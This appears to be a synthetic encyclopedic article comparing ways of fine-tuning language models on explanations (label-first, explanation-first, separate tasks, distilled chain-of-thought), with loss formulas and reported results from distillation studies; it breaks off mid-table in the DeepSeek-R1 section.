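# Chain-of-thought augmentation and distilled chain-of-thought in fine-tuning: cost, accuracy and when explanations help

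## Labels, explanations and the ways to train on them

Chain-of-thought augmentation and distilled chain-of-thought are two ways to fine-tune a language model on explanations as well as answers. In chain-of-thought augmentation, the model learns from explanations during training but still answers directly at test time. In distilled chain-of-thought, the model learns to write out its reasoning before each answer by imitating another model. The simpler alternative to both is to train on answers alone. The choice of method affects the model's accuracy and how much text it has to produce per question.

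Most of the research concerns tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or picking one option in a multiple-choice test. The answer the model must give is the label. An explanation is text that gives the reason a label is right. Many papers call it a rationale or a chain of thought, although "chain of thought" originally had a narrower meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the term for steps that lead up to an answer, and noted that explanations typically come after one.

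### Fine-tuning and its loss

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It generates text by picking a token based on those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define fine-tuning as taking a model already trained on a large general body of text and training it further on new data. Here, each new example has an input, such as a question, and a target, the text the model should learn to produce.

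The quantity that training tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss. For an input $x$ and a target of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before position $t$. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds 0.11, and at 1 nothing. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the average falls. The question itself usually stays out of the sum: in the software that Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents, the loss by default covers only the completion when the data come as prompts and completions.

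At every position the model sees the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin), a term unrelated to teacher models. Every token also has equal weight in the average loss, so if a target has a one-token label and a nineteen-token explanation, the label gets a twentieth of the weight. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, warn that long explanations can therefore leave the model learning too little about the label.

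### Teacher and student

The teacher is the model that writes the explanations, and the student is the model, usually a smaller one, that learns from them. This arrangement is known as distillation. *KDFP* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Bucilua and colleagues compressed a large model into a small one by training the small one on synthetic data. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean then trained students on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, called "soft targets", instead of a single right answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) reports an experiment in which they trained a speech recognition model on only 3% of the training data. The model reached 44.5% accuracy on the test data with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets from a teacher that had learned from the full set. The second result is close to the 58.9% reached by a model trained on all the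 data.

Anyone who distils from a commercial model normally sees only its text, not its probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the soft target then collapses to the one token the teacher wrote, and the distillation loss becomes the cross-entropy loss above. Distilling from a teacher's text is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on targets that a model wrote.

Those targets may contain only answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in companies, defines "distillation without rationale" as training the student on inputs paired with the teacher's answers, without the reasoning between them. Adding an explanation puts some of that reasoning into the target. Researchers disagree about whether the student gains from the reasoning itself or from something simpler in the text.

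### One question, four targets

A training question might be "Which of these keeps tea hot longest: (A) a paper cup, (B) a china mug or (C) a vacuum flask?" The label is C. A teacher might explain: "A vacuum flask has an airless gap in its wall, and heat crosses that gap slowly." This material yields four kinds of training target.

| Format | Input | Target | What the model must write at test time before the answer can be read |
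|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | The question | C | Nothing |
| Label-first | The question | C. Explanation: A vacuum flask has an airless gap in its wall, and heat crosses that gap slowly. | Nothing; generation can stop after "C" |
| Explanation-first | The question | A vacuum flask has an airless gap in its wall, and heat crosses that gap slowly. Answer: C | The whole explanation |
| Separate tasks | (1) "Label:" and the question; (2) "Explain:" and the question | (1) C; (2) A vacuum flask has an airless gap in its wall, and heat crosses that gap slowly. | Nothing, if the input begins with "Label:" |

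Label-only training is the point of comparison for the other training methods. A model's score after label-only training is its baseline, and the gap between the baseline and a perfect score is its headroom. A model with a baseline of 63% has 37 points of headroom.

Training a model to give the label before the explanation requires no special method. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5, a Google model that treats every task as text input and text output, on targets such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The model learned to add an explanation when the input began with the word "explain" and to give only the label otherwise, so the training data could mix examples with and without explanations.

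Explanation-first targets now commonly put the reasoning in a marked block before the answer. *Compress-Distill* (2026) uses this format and removes the block to make a matching answer-only version. Because of teacher forcing, the student learns to predict the label after reading the teacher's explanation, but at test time it has to predict the label after its own. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) identifies a further mismatch when the teacher knew the right label while writing. The student then learns from explanations written with knowledge of the answer, which aren't available at test time. Teachers are often shown the label because this is a simple way to get an explanation that supports the right answer.

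Separate-task training teaches one model both jobs without joining them in one text. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, put one of two prefixes before the input, to call for either the label or the explanation, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. How the two losses combine is a real design choice. Shi and colleagues tried one version, "Mix", that pools the tokens of both tasks in a single average, where long explanations again crowd out labels. Their other version, "Align", averages the label tokens and the explanation tokens separately and then adds the results. Separation has a price if users want to read the explanations. As Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, point out in a survey of these methods, a model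 that writes label and explanation in separate sequences is more likely to produce an explanation that does not match its answer.

### Why a label-first explanation can act only through the weights

The probability of a whole target is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. With $y$ for the label and $r$ for the explanation, the two joined formats break down as follows:

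$$\text{label-first:}\quad \log p(y, r \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(r \mid x, y)$$

$$\text{explanation-first:}\quad \log p(r, y \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

In the label-first line, the term for the label is $\log p(y \mid x)$, exactly as in label-only training. The explanation does not appear in it. At test time the model reads the question about tea and writes "C"; an explanation that follows comes too late to change the letter. If the model had written "A", it would go on to explain why a paper cup keeps tea hot. (Beam search, which compares several complete texts and keeps the most probable, is an exception, but it gives up the option of stopping at the label.)

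If a label-first model beats the baseline, the gain must therefore come from training. The same weights produce the label and the explanation. Training that makes the words "airless gap" more probable after a question about flasks changes how the model processes the question, which may change the letter it picks for another question about heat. The change may just as well leave label accuracy the same or lower it. The same reasoning applies to separate-task training, where the label and the explanation never appear in the same text.

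Explanation-first training can also improve the model's weights, but it lets the explanation affect the answer directly as well. The label term is $\log p(y \mid x, r)$, so the model conditions its answer on the explanation. A correct intermediate step can make a hard question easy to answer, while a wrong step can lead to a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues separated the two paths in an experiment with prompting rather than fine-tuning. They showed large models a few worked examples with the reasoning placed after the answer instead of before it. On grade-school mathematics problems, the models then did about as well as with no reasoning at all. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the experiment couldn't test whether explanations help by changing them. The result is therefore little evidence about label-first training, where explanations can help only through the weights.

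### From human explanations to machine-written ones

Research on explanations as training targets began with human-written explanations. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added them to an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

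Crowd workers saw the sentences and the label, highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation using some of those words. The researchers searched for formulaic answers and had 11% of the explanations rewritten. In a sample of 1,000, they still found an error rate of 9.62%, and almost 20% for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second.

The same paper tested early versions of both orders. Its label-first network, which predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it, scored 83.96% on the test set. The same network without explanations scored 84.01%, so the explanations barely changed accuracy. The explanation-first system scored lower, between 81.59% and 81.71%. It was more constrained than present-day systems, because its second half had to choose the label from the generated explanation alone, without seeing the two sentences. However, its explanations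 were better. The researchers checked 100 test items by hand and judged 49.8% of the explanations correct with the simpler of two designs, compared with 34.68% for the label-first network, even among only the items it had labelled correctly.

At first, larger pretrained models also gained little from explanations. Hase and colleagues reported in 2020 that T5 performed about as well when trained with human explanations as when trained on labels alone. The poor quality of the explanations may have been the reason. Narang and colleagues found that many entries in CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, were poor or made no sense. For example, the explanation for a question whose answer was "printer" was "health complications".

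From 2022, researchers could have large language models write the explanations instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, gave GPT-3 seven examples with human explanations and had it explain the training questions of three datasets. In one variant, GPT-3 reasoned to an answer, and the researchers dropped the explanation if the answer was wrong. In another, GPT-3 was given the right answer and justified it. In a third, it justified the right answer only when its own reasoning had failed. The researchers combined each set of explanations with three ways of training a small T5 on two tasks. All nine combinations beat label-only training on all three datasets, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. These gains are small, but the same kind of training had not helped T5 at all with human explanations.

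In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues used explanations from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to train student models with as few as 220 million. They noted that human explanations are expensive, whereas PaLM could write one for every training example when prompted with a few worked examples.

### Names that cover more than one method

The literature has no settled vocabulary. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) uses "CoT-augmented distillation" whether the explanation comes before or after the label, so the term covers both chain-of-thought augmentation and distilled chain-of-thought. Chen and colleagues group "pre-thinking", "post-thinking" and "multi-task learning" under chain-of-thought fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues call the explanation-first order "Reason" and the label-first order "Explain".

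Even an exact description of the training data may not show whether a model reasons before it answers. MT-CoT, one of three methods from Li and colleagues, trains the student to answer directly and, as a second task, to write an explanation followed by the answer. The reported scores come from the direct answers, so the results belong with chain-of-thought augmentation, although the name suggests a model that reasons first. A student can also be trained to work either way. In *Kakugo* (2026), a project that distils models for languages with little training data, the student reasons first only when a particular system instruction is present.

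Training on explanations can appear to help or hurt depending on whether the model writes an explanation before answering at test time. Shi and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model with their "Align" method and tested it on five Chinese language-understanding tasks. It averaged 77.03 when it answered directly and 65.50 when it wrote an explanation first, against a baseline of 73.39. The same weights therefore gave a gain of 3.6 points or a loss of 7.9. Results from training on explanations are comparable only when the models answer in the same way at test time.

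An average can also hide differences in how a method affects subgroups, which are parts of the test data that share a trait, such as the writer's dialect, a patient's sex or the group a text is about. The overall score can rise while one subgroup's score stays the same or falls.

Researchers and developers can defend any of three positions on training with explanations. Supporters of chain-of-thought augmentation hold that training on explanations improves the model's weights, and that the trained model can then answer immediately. Supporters of distilled chain-of-thought hold that hard questions need intermediate steps, which help most when the model writes them down and bases its answer on them. Supporters of label-only training argue that the label is the output the task requires, and that explanations take effort to produce and can draw training away from the label.

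## The case for using explanations only in training

A label contains very little information. In a task with three possible labels, it supplies at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, and the model has to work out which features of the input led to it. An explanation can name those features. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a room 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, whose owner has 16 square feet of carpet and needs to know how much more to buy. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. A small model trained only on answers may need many such problems to learn that area is length times width, a rule the explanation includes.

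Supporters of chain-of-thought augmentation argue that a student model can learn the rule behind the labels from explanations in training, then apply it without writing an explanation. The trained model takes no more compute to run than one trained only on labels, and it can't reach a wrong answer by following a faulty explanation it wrote. If this is right, explanations should help most when labelled examples are scarce, since a large enough set of labels could teach the same rule.

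### Distilling Step-by-Step

The best-known evidence for this position comes from Hsieh and colleagues (2023). For each task, they wrote about ten worked examples, each with a question, an explanation and a label. They placed these examples before every training question in a prompt to PaLM, which then generated an explanation and a label for that question. The prompt did not include the correct label for the new question, so PaLM could explain a wrong one.

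The researchers then trained the student, a T5 model, on labels and PaLM's explanations as separate tasks. They used human labels where those existed and PaLM's labels otherwise. At test time they asked the student only for the label, so they needed neither PaLM nor a written explanation.

They tested the method on e-SNLI and three other datasets. ANLI has the same kind of task as e-SNLI but is harder, CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions with five options, and SVAMP has arithmetic word problems. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 220-million-parameter T5 student trained on each full dataset.

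| Dataset | Label-only | Separate tasks, PaLM explanations | Separate tasks, GPT-NeoX explanations | Explanation-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.38 | 89.51 | 89.12 | 88.88 |
| ANLI | 43.58 | 49.58 | 48.15 | 43.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.19 | 63.29 | 63.25 | 61.37 |
| SVAMP | 62.63 | 65.50 | 63.00 | 63.00 |

Separate-task training with PaLM's explanations beat the baseline on every dataset, but the gain was large only on ANLI. Explanations from GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters to PaLM's 540 billion, produced most of PaLM's gain on three datasets but very little of it on SVAMP.

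The savings in data look more impressive. With explanations, the student needed only an eighth of e-SNLI, a quarter of ANLI, three quarters of CommonsenseQA and four fifths of SVAMP to beat label-only training on the whole of each dataset. The e-SNLI figure needs some care, though, because accuracy there rises so slowly with more data that even a small gain is equivalent to a great deal of data. The student was already above 88.38% with an eighth of the dataset and reached 89.51% with all of it, an increase of less than 1.2 points.

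Hsieh and colleagues also compared their students with PaLM itself. A student with 220 million parameters beat PaLM on e-SNLI, one with 770 million beat it on ANLI and SVAMP, and one with 11 billion beat it on CommonsenseQA. On ANLI, the 770-million-parameter student needed only 80% of the training data to beat PaLM, while the same model trained only on labels fell short even with all the data. When the students learned from PaLM's labels instead of human ones, they still beat PaLM on three datasets. On SVAMP, they caught up only after the researchers added unlabelled problems from another collection.

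These comparisons made the paper famous, but they are now mostly of historical interest. PaLM's prompt contained about ten examples of each task, whereas the students were fine-tuned on whole datasets, and later models have far surpassed PaLM. The comparison with label-only training of the same student is better evidence for the method.

### Small training sets

Li and colleagues had tested the same idea a year earlier with three versions of the second task. In MT-Re the student writes only the explanation, in MT-Ra it gives the label and then justifies it, and in MT-CoT it reasons towards the label. All three use the loss

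$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

and the researchers chose $\alpha$ from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. MT-Re never came first with any of the three sets of explanations. Li and colleagues suspect that the student learns more easily how an explanation relates to a label when both appear in the same text.

Their experiments with small training sets directly test the prediction about scarce labels. With 50 CommonsenseQA questions, label-only training reached 21.9%, barely better than guessing among five options, and training with explanations reached 29.3%. The gap shrank from 7.3 points to 2.1 with 400 questions and to 1.5 with the full dataset. OpenbookQA, a set of science questions with four options, fits the prediction less well. The gain there was 2.7 points with 50 questions, rose to 5.9 with 400 and fell back to 2.6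 with the full set of nearly 5,000. A student may need some minimum number of examples before explanations help it much.

The best value of $\alpha$ also changed with the amount of data. On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.1 with 50 questions and 0.6 with 400. At 0.1, the explanation has nine times the weight of the label.

The gains on CommonsenseQA and another dataset, StrategyQA, may be inflated, because Li and colleagues both chose $\alpha$ and reported accuracy on development data. If these were the same questions, training with explanations had nine chances to do well, compared with one for the baseline. The gains are similar on OpenbookQA, which has a separate test set, so this selection is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

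### Answering first and explaining afterwards

In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue for label-first targets. They gave the teacher model the right answer, asked it to explain step by step why that answer was right, and trained small student models on the results.

The researchers' main argument is that small models make reasoning mistakes, and that a model that reasons before answering will base its answer on those mistakes. One test question was whether a 2-euro coin would float across the Red Sea. The explanation-first student generated an explanation that the coin would float and was pure silver, then answered "Yes". The label-first student correctly answered "No" before generating its explanation, which was also muddled. Stopping at the label also made the label-first student at least 50 times faster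 on the three datasets where the researchers measured speed.

Chen and colleagues also argue that label-first training concentrates learning on hard examples. In their account, a student that gets the answer wrong has to generate a strange justification, which differs more from the teacher's explanation and so raises the loss. This is hard to reconcile with teacher forcing, where the explanation always follows the correct label, whatever the student would have answered. The student therefore has no wrong answer to justify during training. Hard questions may still have explanations that are harder to predict, but that would be just as true in the other formats.

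On twelve reasoning tasks, label-first training usually beat both explanation-first and separate-task training, but all three fell below the baseline on some tasks. The researchers attributed this to the wording of the explanations, which varied in quality from task to task. They then trained the student to match a compressed internal representation of the explanation instead of reproducing the teacher's exact words. This method, which gave the first version of the paper its title, *Post-Semantic-Thinking*, did at least as well as label-only training on all twelve tasks. On StrategyQA, it also lost less accuracy than the other methods when the explanations came from a weaker teacher or were missing a random tenth of their words.

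In the later version of the paper, the researchers concede that some questions need reasoning before the answer. One example requires the student to work out how many Wednesdays there are in a year and how long it takes to read the Bible 15 times. The researchers added a module that estimates how complex a question is and chooses whether the reasoning or the answer comes first.

A more recent experiment removes the label from the loss altogether. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, had models write justifications for answers and then trained them on these, with the loss

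$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(c_i \mid x, y, c_{<i})$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_T$ are the tokens of the justification. The answer $y$ is there for the model to read, but training never directly makes it more probable. Any improvement in the answers must therefore come from what the justifications do to the weights.

Across ten models and nine benchmarks, the trained models beat the original models' direct answers in 91% of cases. Some of that gain needs no training. Instructing a model to answer first and then justify the answer improved results in 85% of cases, presumably because the model reads the instruction before it answers. Training still beat the instruction in 73% of cases, by a relative average of 7.2%.

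This is good evidence that explanations can improve answers by changing a model's weights, but it is weaker evidence of how much they help. Sin and colleagues did not compare their method with label-only training, and relative gains look large when scores are very low. With the instruction alone, for example, one Llama model doubled its score on a set of competition problems, from 1.44% to 2.88%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the average relative gain from the instruction was only 1.25%, close to the null result that Wei and colleagues had reported for reasoning placed after the answer. Sin and colleagues also cite two studies of vision tasks in which answer-first fine-tuning did worse than fine-tuning without reasoning.

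### How much the label should count

Long explanations can crowd out labels when the loss is an average over all tokens, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the label has $T_y$ tokens with an average loss of $\bar\ell_y$, and the explanation has $T_r$ tokens with an average loss of $\bar\ell_r$. Averaging over all the tokens gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{T_y}{T_y+T_r}\,\bar\ell_y + \frac{T_r}{T_y+T_r}\,\bar\ell_r$$

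With a one-token label and a 99-token explanation, this is $0.01\,\bar\ell_y + 0.99\,\bar\ell_r$. The label gets 1% of the weight, although it is the only part that counts at test time. The probability of the right label could drop from 0.9 to 0.1, and the total loss would still fall if each explanation token became 2.3% more probable.

Averaging the two parts separately and adding the results gives $\bar\ell_y + \bar\ell_r$, in which they have equal weight however long the explanation is.

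Shi and colleagues use the first kind of average in "Mix" and the second in "Align", their two versions of separate-task training. A Mix batch $B$ is a random draw of targets $z$, some of them labels and others explanations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mix}} = \frac{\sum_{z \in B}\sum_{t}\ell(z_t)}{\sum_{z \in B}|z|}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of tokens in target $z$, and $\ell(z_t)$ is the loss on its token $t$. Align takes both the label $y_i$ and the explanation $r_i$ of every question $i$ in the batch, and averages labels and explanations separately:

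$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Align}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell(y_{i,t})}{\sum_{i}|y_i|} + \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell(r_{i,t})}{\sum_{i}|r_i|}$$

In a batch with four one-token labels and four 99-token explanations, Mix gives every token a weight of 1/400, so the labels together get 1% of the total weight. Align gives each label token a weight of 1/4 and each explanation token a weight of 1/396.

Equal weight is a sensible default and worked best when Shi and colleagues varied the balance, but Li and colleagues got their best results with 50 questions by giving explanations most of the weight. In *ThinkAnswer Loss*, Yang, Wu and colleagues change the kind of loss as well as its weight. They train the student's reasoning to match the teacher's in meaning, but not necessarily in wording, and keep a stricter loss for the answer.

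Hsieh and colleagues' explanation-first student scored below the baseline on ANLI and CommonsenseQA, while separate-task training beat the baseline. But the explanation-first student learned the explanation and the label as a single sequence with a single loss, so its labels also had less weight in the loss. Its lower scores may be due to the order, the weighting or both.

### Two designs from 2026

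A model can also predict the label with a separate component. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added a classification head to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The head is a small network that turns the model's internal state at the end of the prompt into a probability, before the model has written anything. The rest of the model learns to write an explanation followed by a label in words. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so long explanations can't reduce the weight given to the head's label.

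To build the training data, the researchers had another model attempt each question up to five times. They kept the first explanation that led to the right label and dropped the question if none did. They included explanations mainly to preserve the model's ability to write. When they trained a model on classification alone, its text deteriorated from the start, and by the thirteenth pass through the data it was producing strings such as "Pom Pomuppy Pom Pom".

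Researchers tested CLSGen on predicting from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 or 90 days, and on judging whether a study's abstract supports a medical claim. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | CLSGen | Convolutional network trained from scratch | Prompted Llama, majority of ten answers |
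|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.8586 | 0.8582 | 0.7455 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.8574 | 0.8360 | 0.7164 |
| Support for a medical claim | 0.9457 | 0.8527 | 0.9383 |

CLSGen ranked first each time, although its lead over a much simpler network on 30-day mortality was negligible. The comparison did not include the same Llama model with a classification head and no explanations. The results therefore show that one model can classify well and still write explanations, but they do not show whether the explanations improved its classification.

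Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, took a different approach with RAKSHAK, a system that sorts chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six categories, from harmless to extremist. Their student, DeBERTa, is a classifier and cannot generate text, so they added the explanations to its input instead of training it to write them. A teacher explained 5,000 of the roughly 59,000 training messages, favoring rare categories. The student's input included these explanations alongside the messages during training, but only the messages at test time.

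On the explained messages, the student therefore learns $p(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of a label given the message and the explanation, but at test time it has to estimate $p(y \mid x)$. The problem is worse because the teacher's explanations name the category, so the student can get the label from the explanation and learn little from the message. More than 90% of the training messages had no explanation, which presumably limited the damage. Karki and colleagues describe the design as following Hsieh and colleagues, but Hsieh and colleagues decided against putting explanations in the input because the model would then need an explanation at test time too.

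RAKSHAK came seventh of 35 teams in a competition, with a macro F1 of 0.5883. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones. A simpler system trained on the same messages scored 0.5512. But besides the explanations, RAKSHAK also had an extra loss that groups messages of the same category together and additional classifiers for the two rarest categories. Karki and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, and they acknowledge that the explanations may have contributed less than the other two.

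### When the explanation does not match the decision

One objection to all these methods is that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its label. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, their label-first student was asked whether the Statue of Liberty would be visible if submerged in the Bohai Sea. Its output began with the correct answer, "Yes", followed by an apology, a statement that the answer was actually no, and three reasons. The researchers present this as a strength because the bad reasoning did not spoil the answer, but it also means that the explanation did not show why the model had answered yes.

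CLSGen has a milder form of the same problem. Yoon and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, to measure agreement between the classification head and the label in the text. Kappa was 0.87 for the medical claims but only 0.61 for both mortality tasks. Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off that turns a probability into a yes or no, but a doctor would still see a probability that contradicts the explanation in those cases.

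The objection matters little for accuracy, because training on explanations only has to make the student label new examples better than label-only training would. A student can learn something useful from predicting explanations even if the ones it writes are unreliable, and whoever deploys it can leave them out.

The objection matters much more if people will read the explanations. Li and colleagues offer readable explanations as a side benefit of their method. They asked annotators to compare explanations from a T5 student with GPT-3's for 100 questions that both models had answered correctly. The annotators preferred GPT-3's in 42% of cases and T5's in 14%, and the rest were ties. That is a respectable result for a much smaller model, but the annotators could not tell whether either explanation described how the model had chosen its answer.

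## The case for training models to reason before they answer

Supporters of distilled chain-of-thought argue that some questions need more sequential steps than a model can carry out before it writes its first token. A language model predicts each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. A model with $L$ layers can therefore carry out at most $L$ sequential steps before it writes its first token, however hard the question is. A longer question requires more total computation, but the model processes the question's tokens in parallel, so the limit stays the same.

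Written tokens raise this limit. Each one goes back in at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it on the next pass. A model that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can spread a calculation over as many as $(T+1)L$ stages. The amount of computation rises too. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, calculate it as

$$C = C_{\text{read}}(l_p) + \sum_{i=1}^{l_g} C_{\text{write}}(l_p + i)$$

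where $l_p$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $l_g$ is the number the model generates. Every written token adds a term to the sum.

Chain-of-thought augmentation may help a model make better use of its $L$ layers, but it doesn't add any. If the argument is right, a model that answers directly will fail on a sufficiently long calculation, however well it was trained.

Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils and 38 loose pencils, and the question is how many pencils it has. To answer directly, a model has to multiply and add before it can be sure of even the first digit of 446. A model that reasons first can write:

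- 17 × 20 = 340
- 17 × 4 = 68
- 340 + 68 = 408
- 408 + 38 = 446

Each line takes one simple operation on numbers that are already in the text. But a mistake in any line carries through to the answer. If the model gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $q$ and never corrects itself, it reaches the right answer with probability $q^n$. For four steps, that is 81% when $q$ is 0.95 and 41% when $q$ is 0.8. Reasoning first improves accuracy when $q^n$ is higher than the model's chance of answering correctly without reasoning. It should help most on problems with several steps that are each easy, and least on questions that depend on a single fact.

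### The first small models trained to reason

Two papers from December 2022 tested whether small models could learn to reason in this way. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022), the teacher was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it to think step by step and kept the explanations that ended in the right answer. They then trained GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to write an explanation before the answer.

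The table gives the 6.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy in percent. For the last column, the teacher wrote up to 64 explanations of each training question for MultiArith and SVAMP, and up to 8 for the other tasks.

| Task | Label-only | Explanation-first | Explanation-first, many explanations per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 24.34 | 20.39 | 24.34 |
| AddSub | 25.21 | 21.01 | 31.09 |
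| MultiArith | 15.00 | 33.33 | 53.33 |
| GSM8K | 6.14 | 6.75 | – |
| AQuA | 15.35 | 24.02 | – |
| SVAMP | 20.67 | 12.67 | 30.33 |
| Date Understanding | 14.41 | 60.36 | 83.78 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 33.78 | 64.44 | 73.33 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 32.67 | 52.67 | 62.00 |
| Coin Flip | 72.00 | 98.67 | 100.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.17 | 56.76 | – |
| StrategyQA | 65.21 | 55.02 | 58.22 |

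With one explanation per question, the student that reasoned first did better on seven tasks and worse on five. Some of its largest gains came on tasks where the model has to keep track of something that changes, which written steps can record. In Coin Flip, for example, several people either turn a coin over or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Even the smallest student scored 99.33% when it reasoned first, compared with 72.00% for a label-only model more than twenty times its size.

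The student lost 19 points on CommonsenseQA and 10 on StrategyQA. Many of these questions depend on knowledge, and extra computation can't supply a fact that the student never learned. The StrategyQA loss is still hard to reconcile with the argument, because its questions also need several steps. On the arithmetic tasks, Ho and colleagues traced a large share of the errors to calculation mistakes, which is the weakness that $q^n$ describes.

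Training on many explanations erased the losses on SingleEq, AddSub and SVAMP. It also gave the student far more text than label-only training did, so the results in the last column reflect more than the order of reasoning and answer. Many of the datasets contain questions built from templates, so near-copies of a test question can appear in training. Ho and colleagues repeated some experiments with no templates shared between training and test questions, and found that the students still had meaningful reasoning ability.

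T5 students did noticeably well with label-only training, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture may explain this. T5 processes each word in the question using all the others, whereas a GPT model uses only the words before it. In their view, this restriction may hold GPT models back unless they write out their reasoning. If so, part of the benefit of writing out reasoning comes from processing the question again after reading all of it.

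In the other paper, *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022), the students were T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters, and the main teacher was PaLM. The researchers gave PaLM the right answer before asking for an explanation, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K's training questions from 59.98% to 79.37%. They discarded the explanations that still ended in a wrong answer. The largest student improved on all three sets of arithmetic problems:

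| Dataset | Label-only | Explanation-first | Explanation-first, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.11 | 21.99 | 38.21 |
| MAWPS | 54.15 | 70.41 | 88.22 |
| ASDiv | 39.64 | 42.12 | 60.73 |

The calculator was a program that corrected each result in the student's equations and carried the correction forward. If the student wrote "5 + 5 = 11" and then doubled 11, the program changed the results to 10 and 20. The large gains from these corrections show that the student often set up a problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. They also show a practical advantage of writing out the steps, which is that a program can then correct the calculations.

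Magister and colleagues found that, on GSM8K, a T5 model with 220 million parameters that reasoned before answering could match the 11-billion-parameter model trained only on answers. However, the larger model solved only 8% of the problems, so this was a low bar.

Their results outside arithmetic were less consistent. They trained students on problems with two coin flips and tested them on longer ones. Training on explanations raised accuracy from 13.10% to 86.70% with three flips, but lowered it slightly with four, from 73.80% to 70.50%. The label-only score on three flips is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so that student had probably learned a shortcut that worked for two flips and failed for three. According to the paper's text, training on explanations also raised StrategyQA accuracy from 68.12% to 71.98%, but its table shows that the higher score came from the human explanations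 supplied with the dataset. The student scored 67.15% with PaLM's explanations and 63.77% with GPT-3's, both below the baseline.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

These early explanations were a few sentences long. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that may write thousands of tokens before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a precursor, R1-Zero, learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. R1-Zero received rewards for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning and answer in a set format. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers doubled the maximum response length late in training, both length and accuracy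 jumped. Because the reward did not depend on length, this is evidence, though not proof, that the extra tokens helped the model answer correctly.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models. The table gives their percentage accuracy on AIME, MATH-500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

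| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
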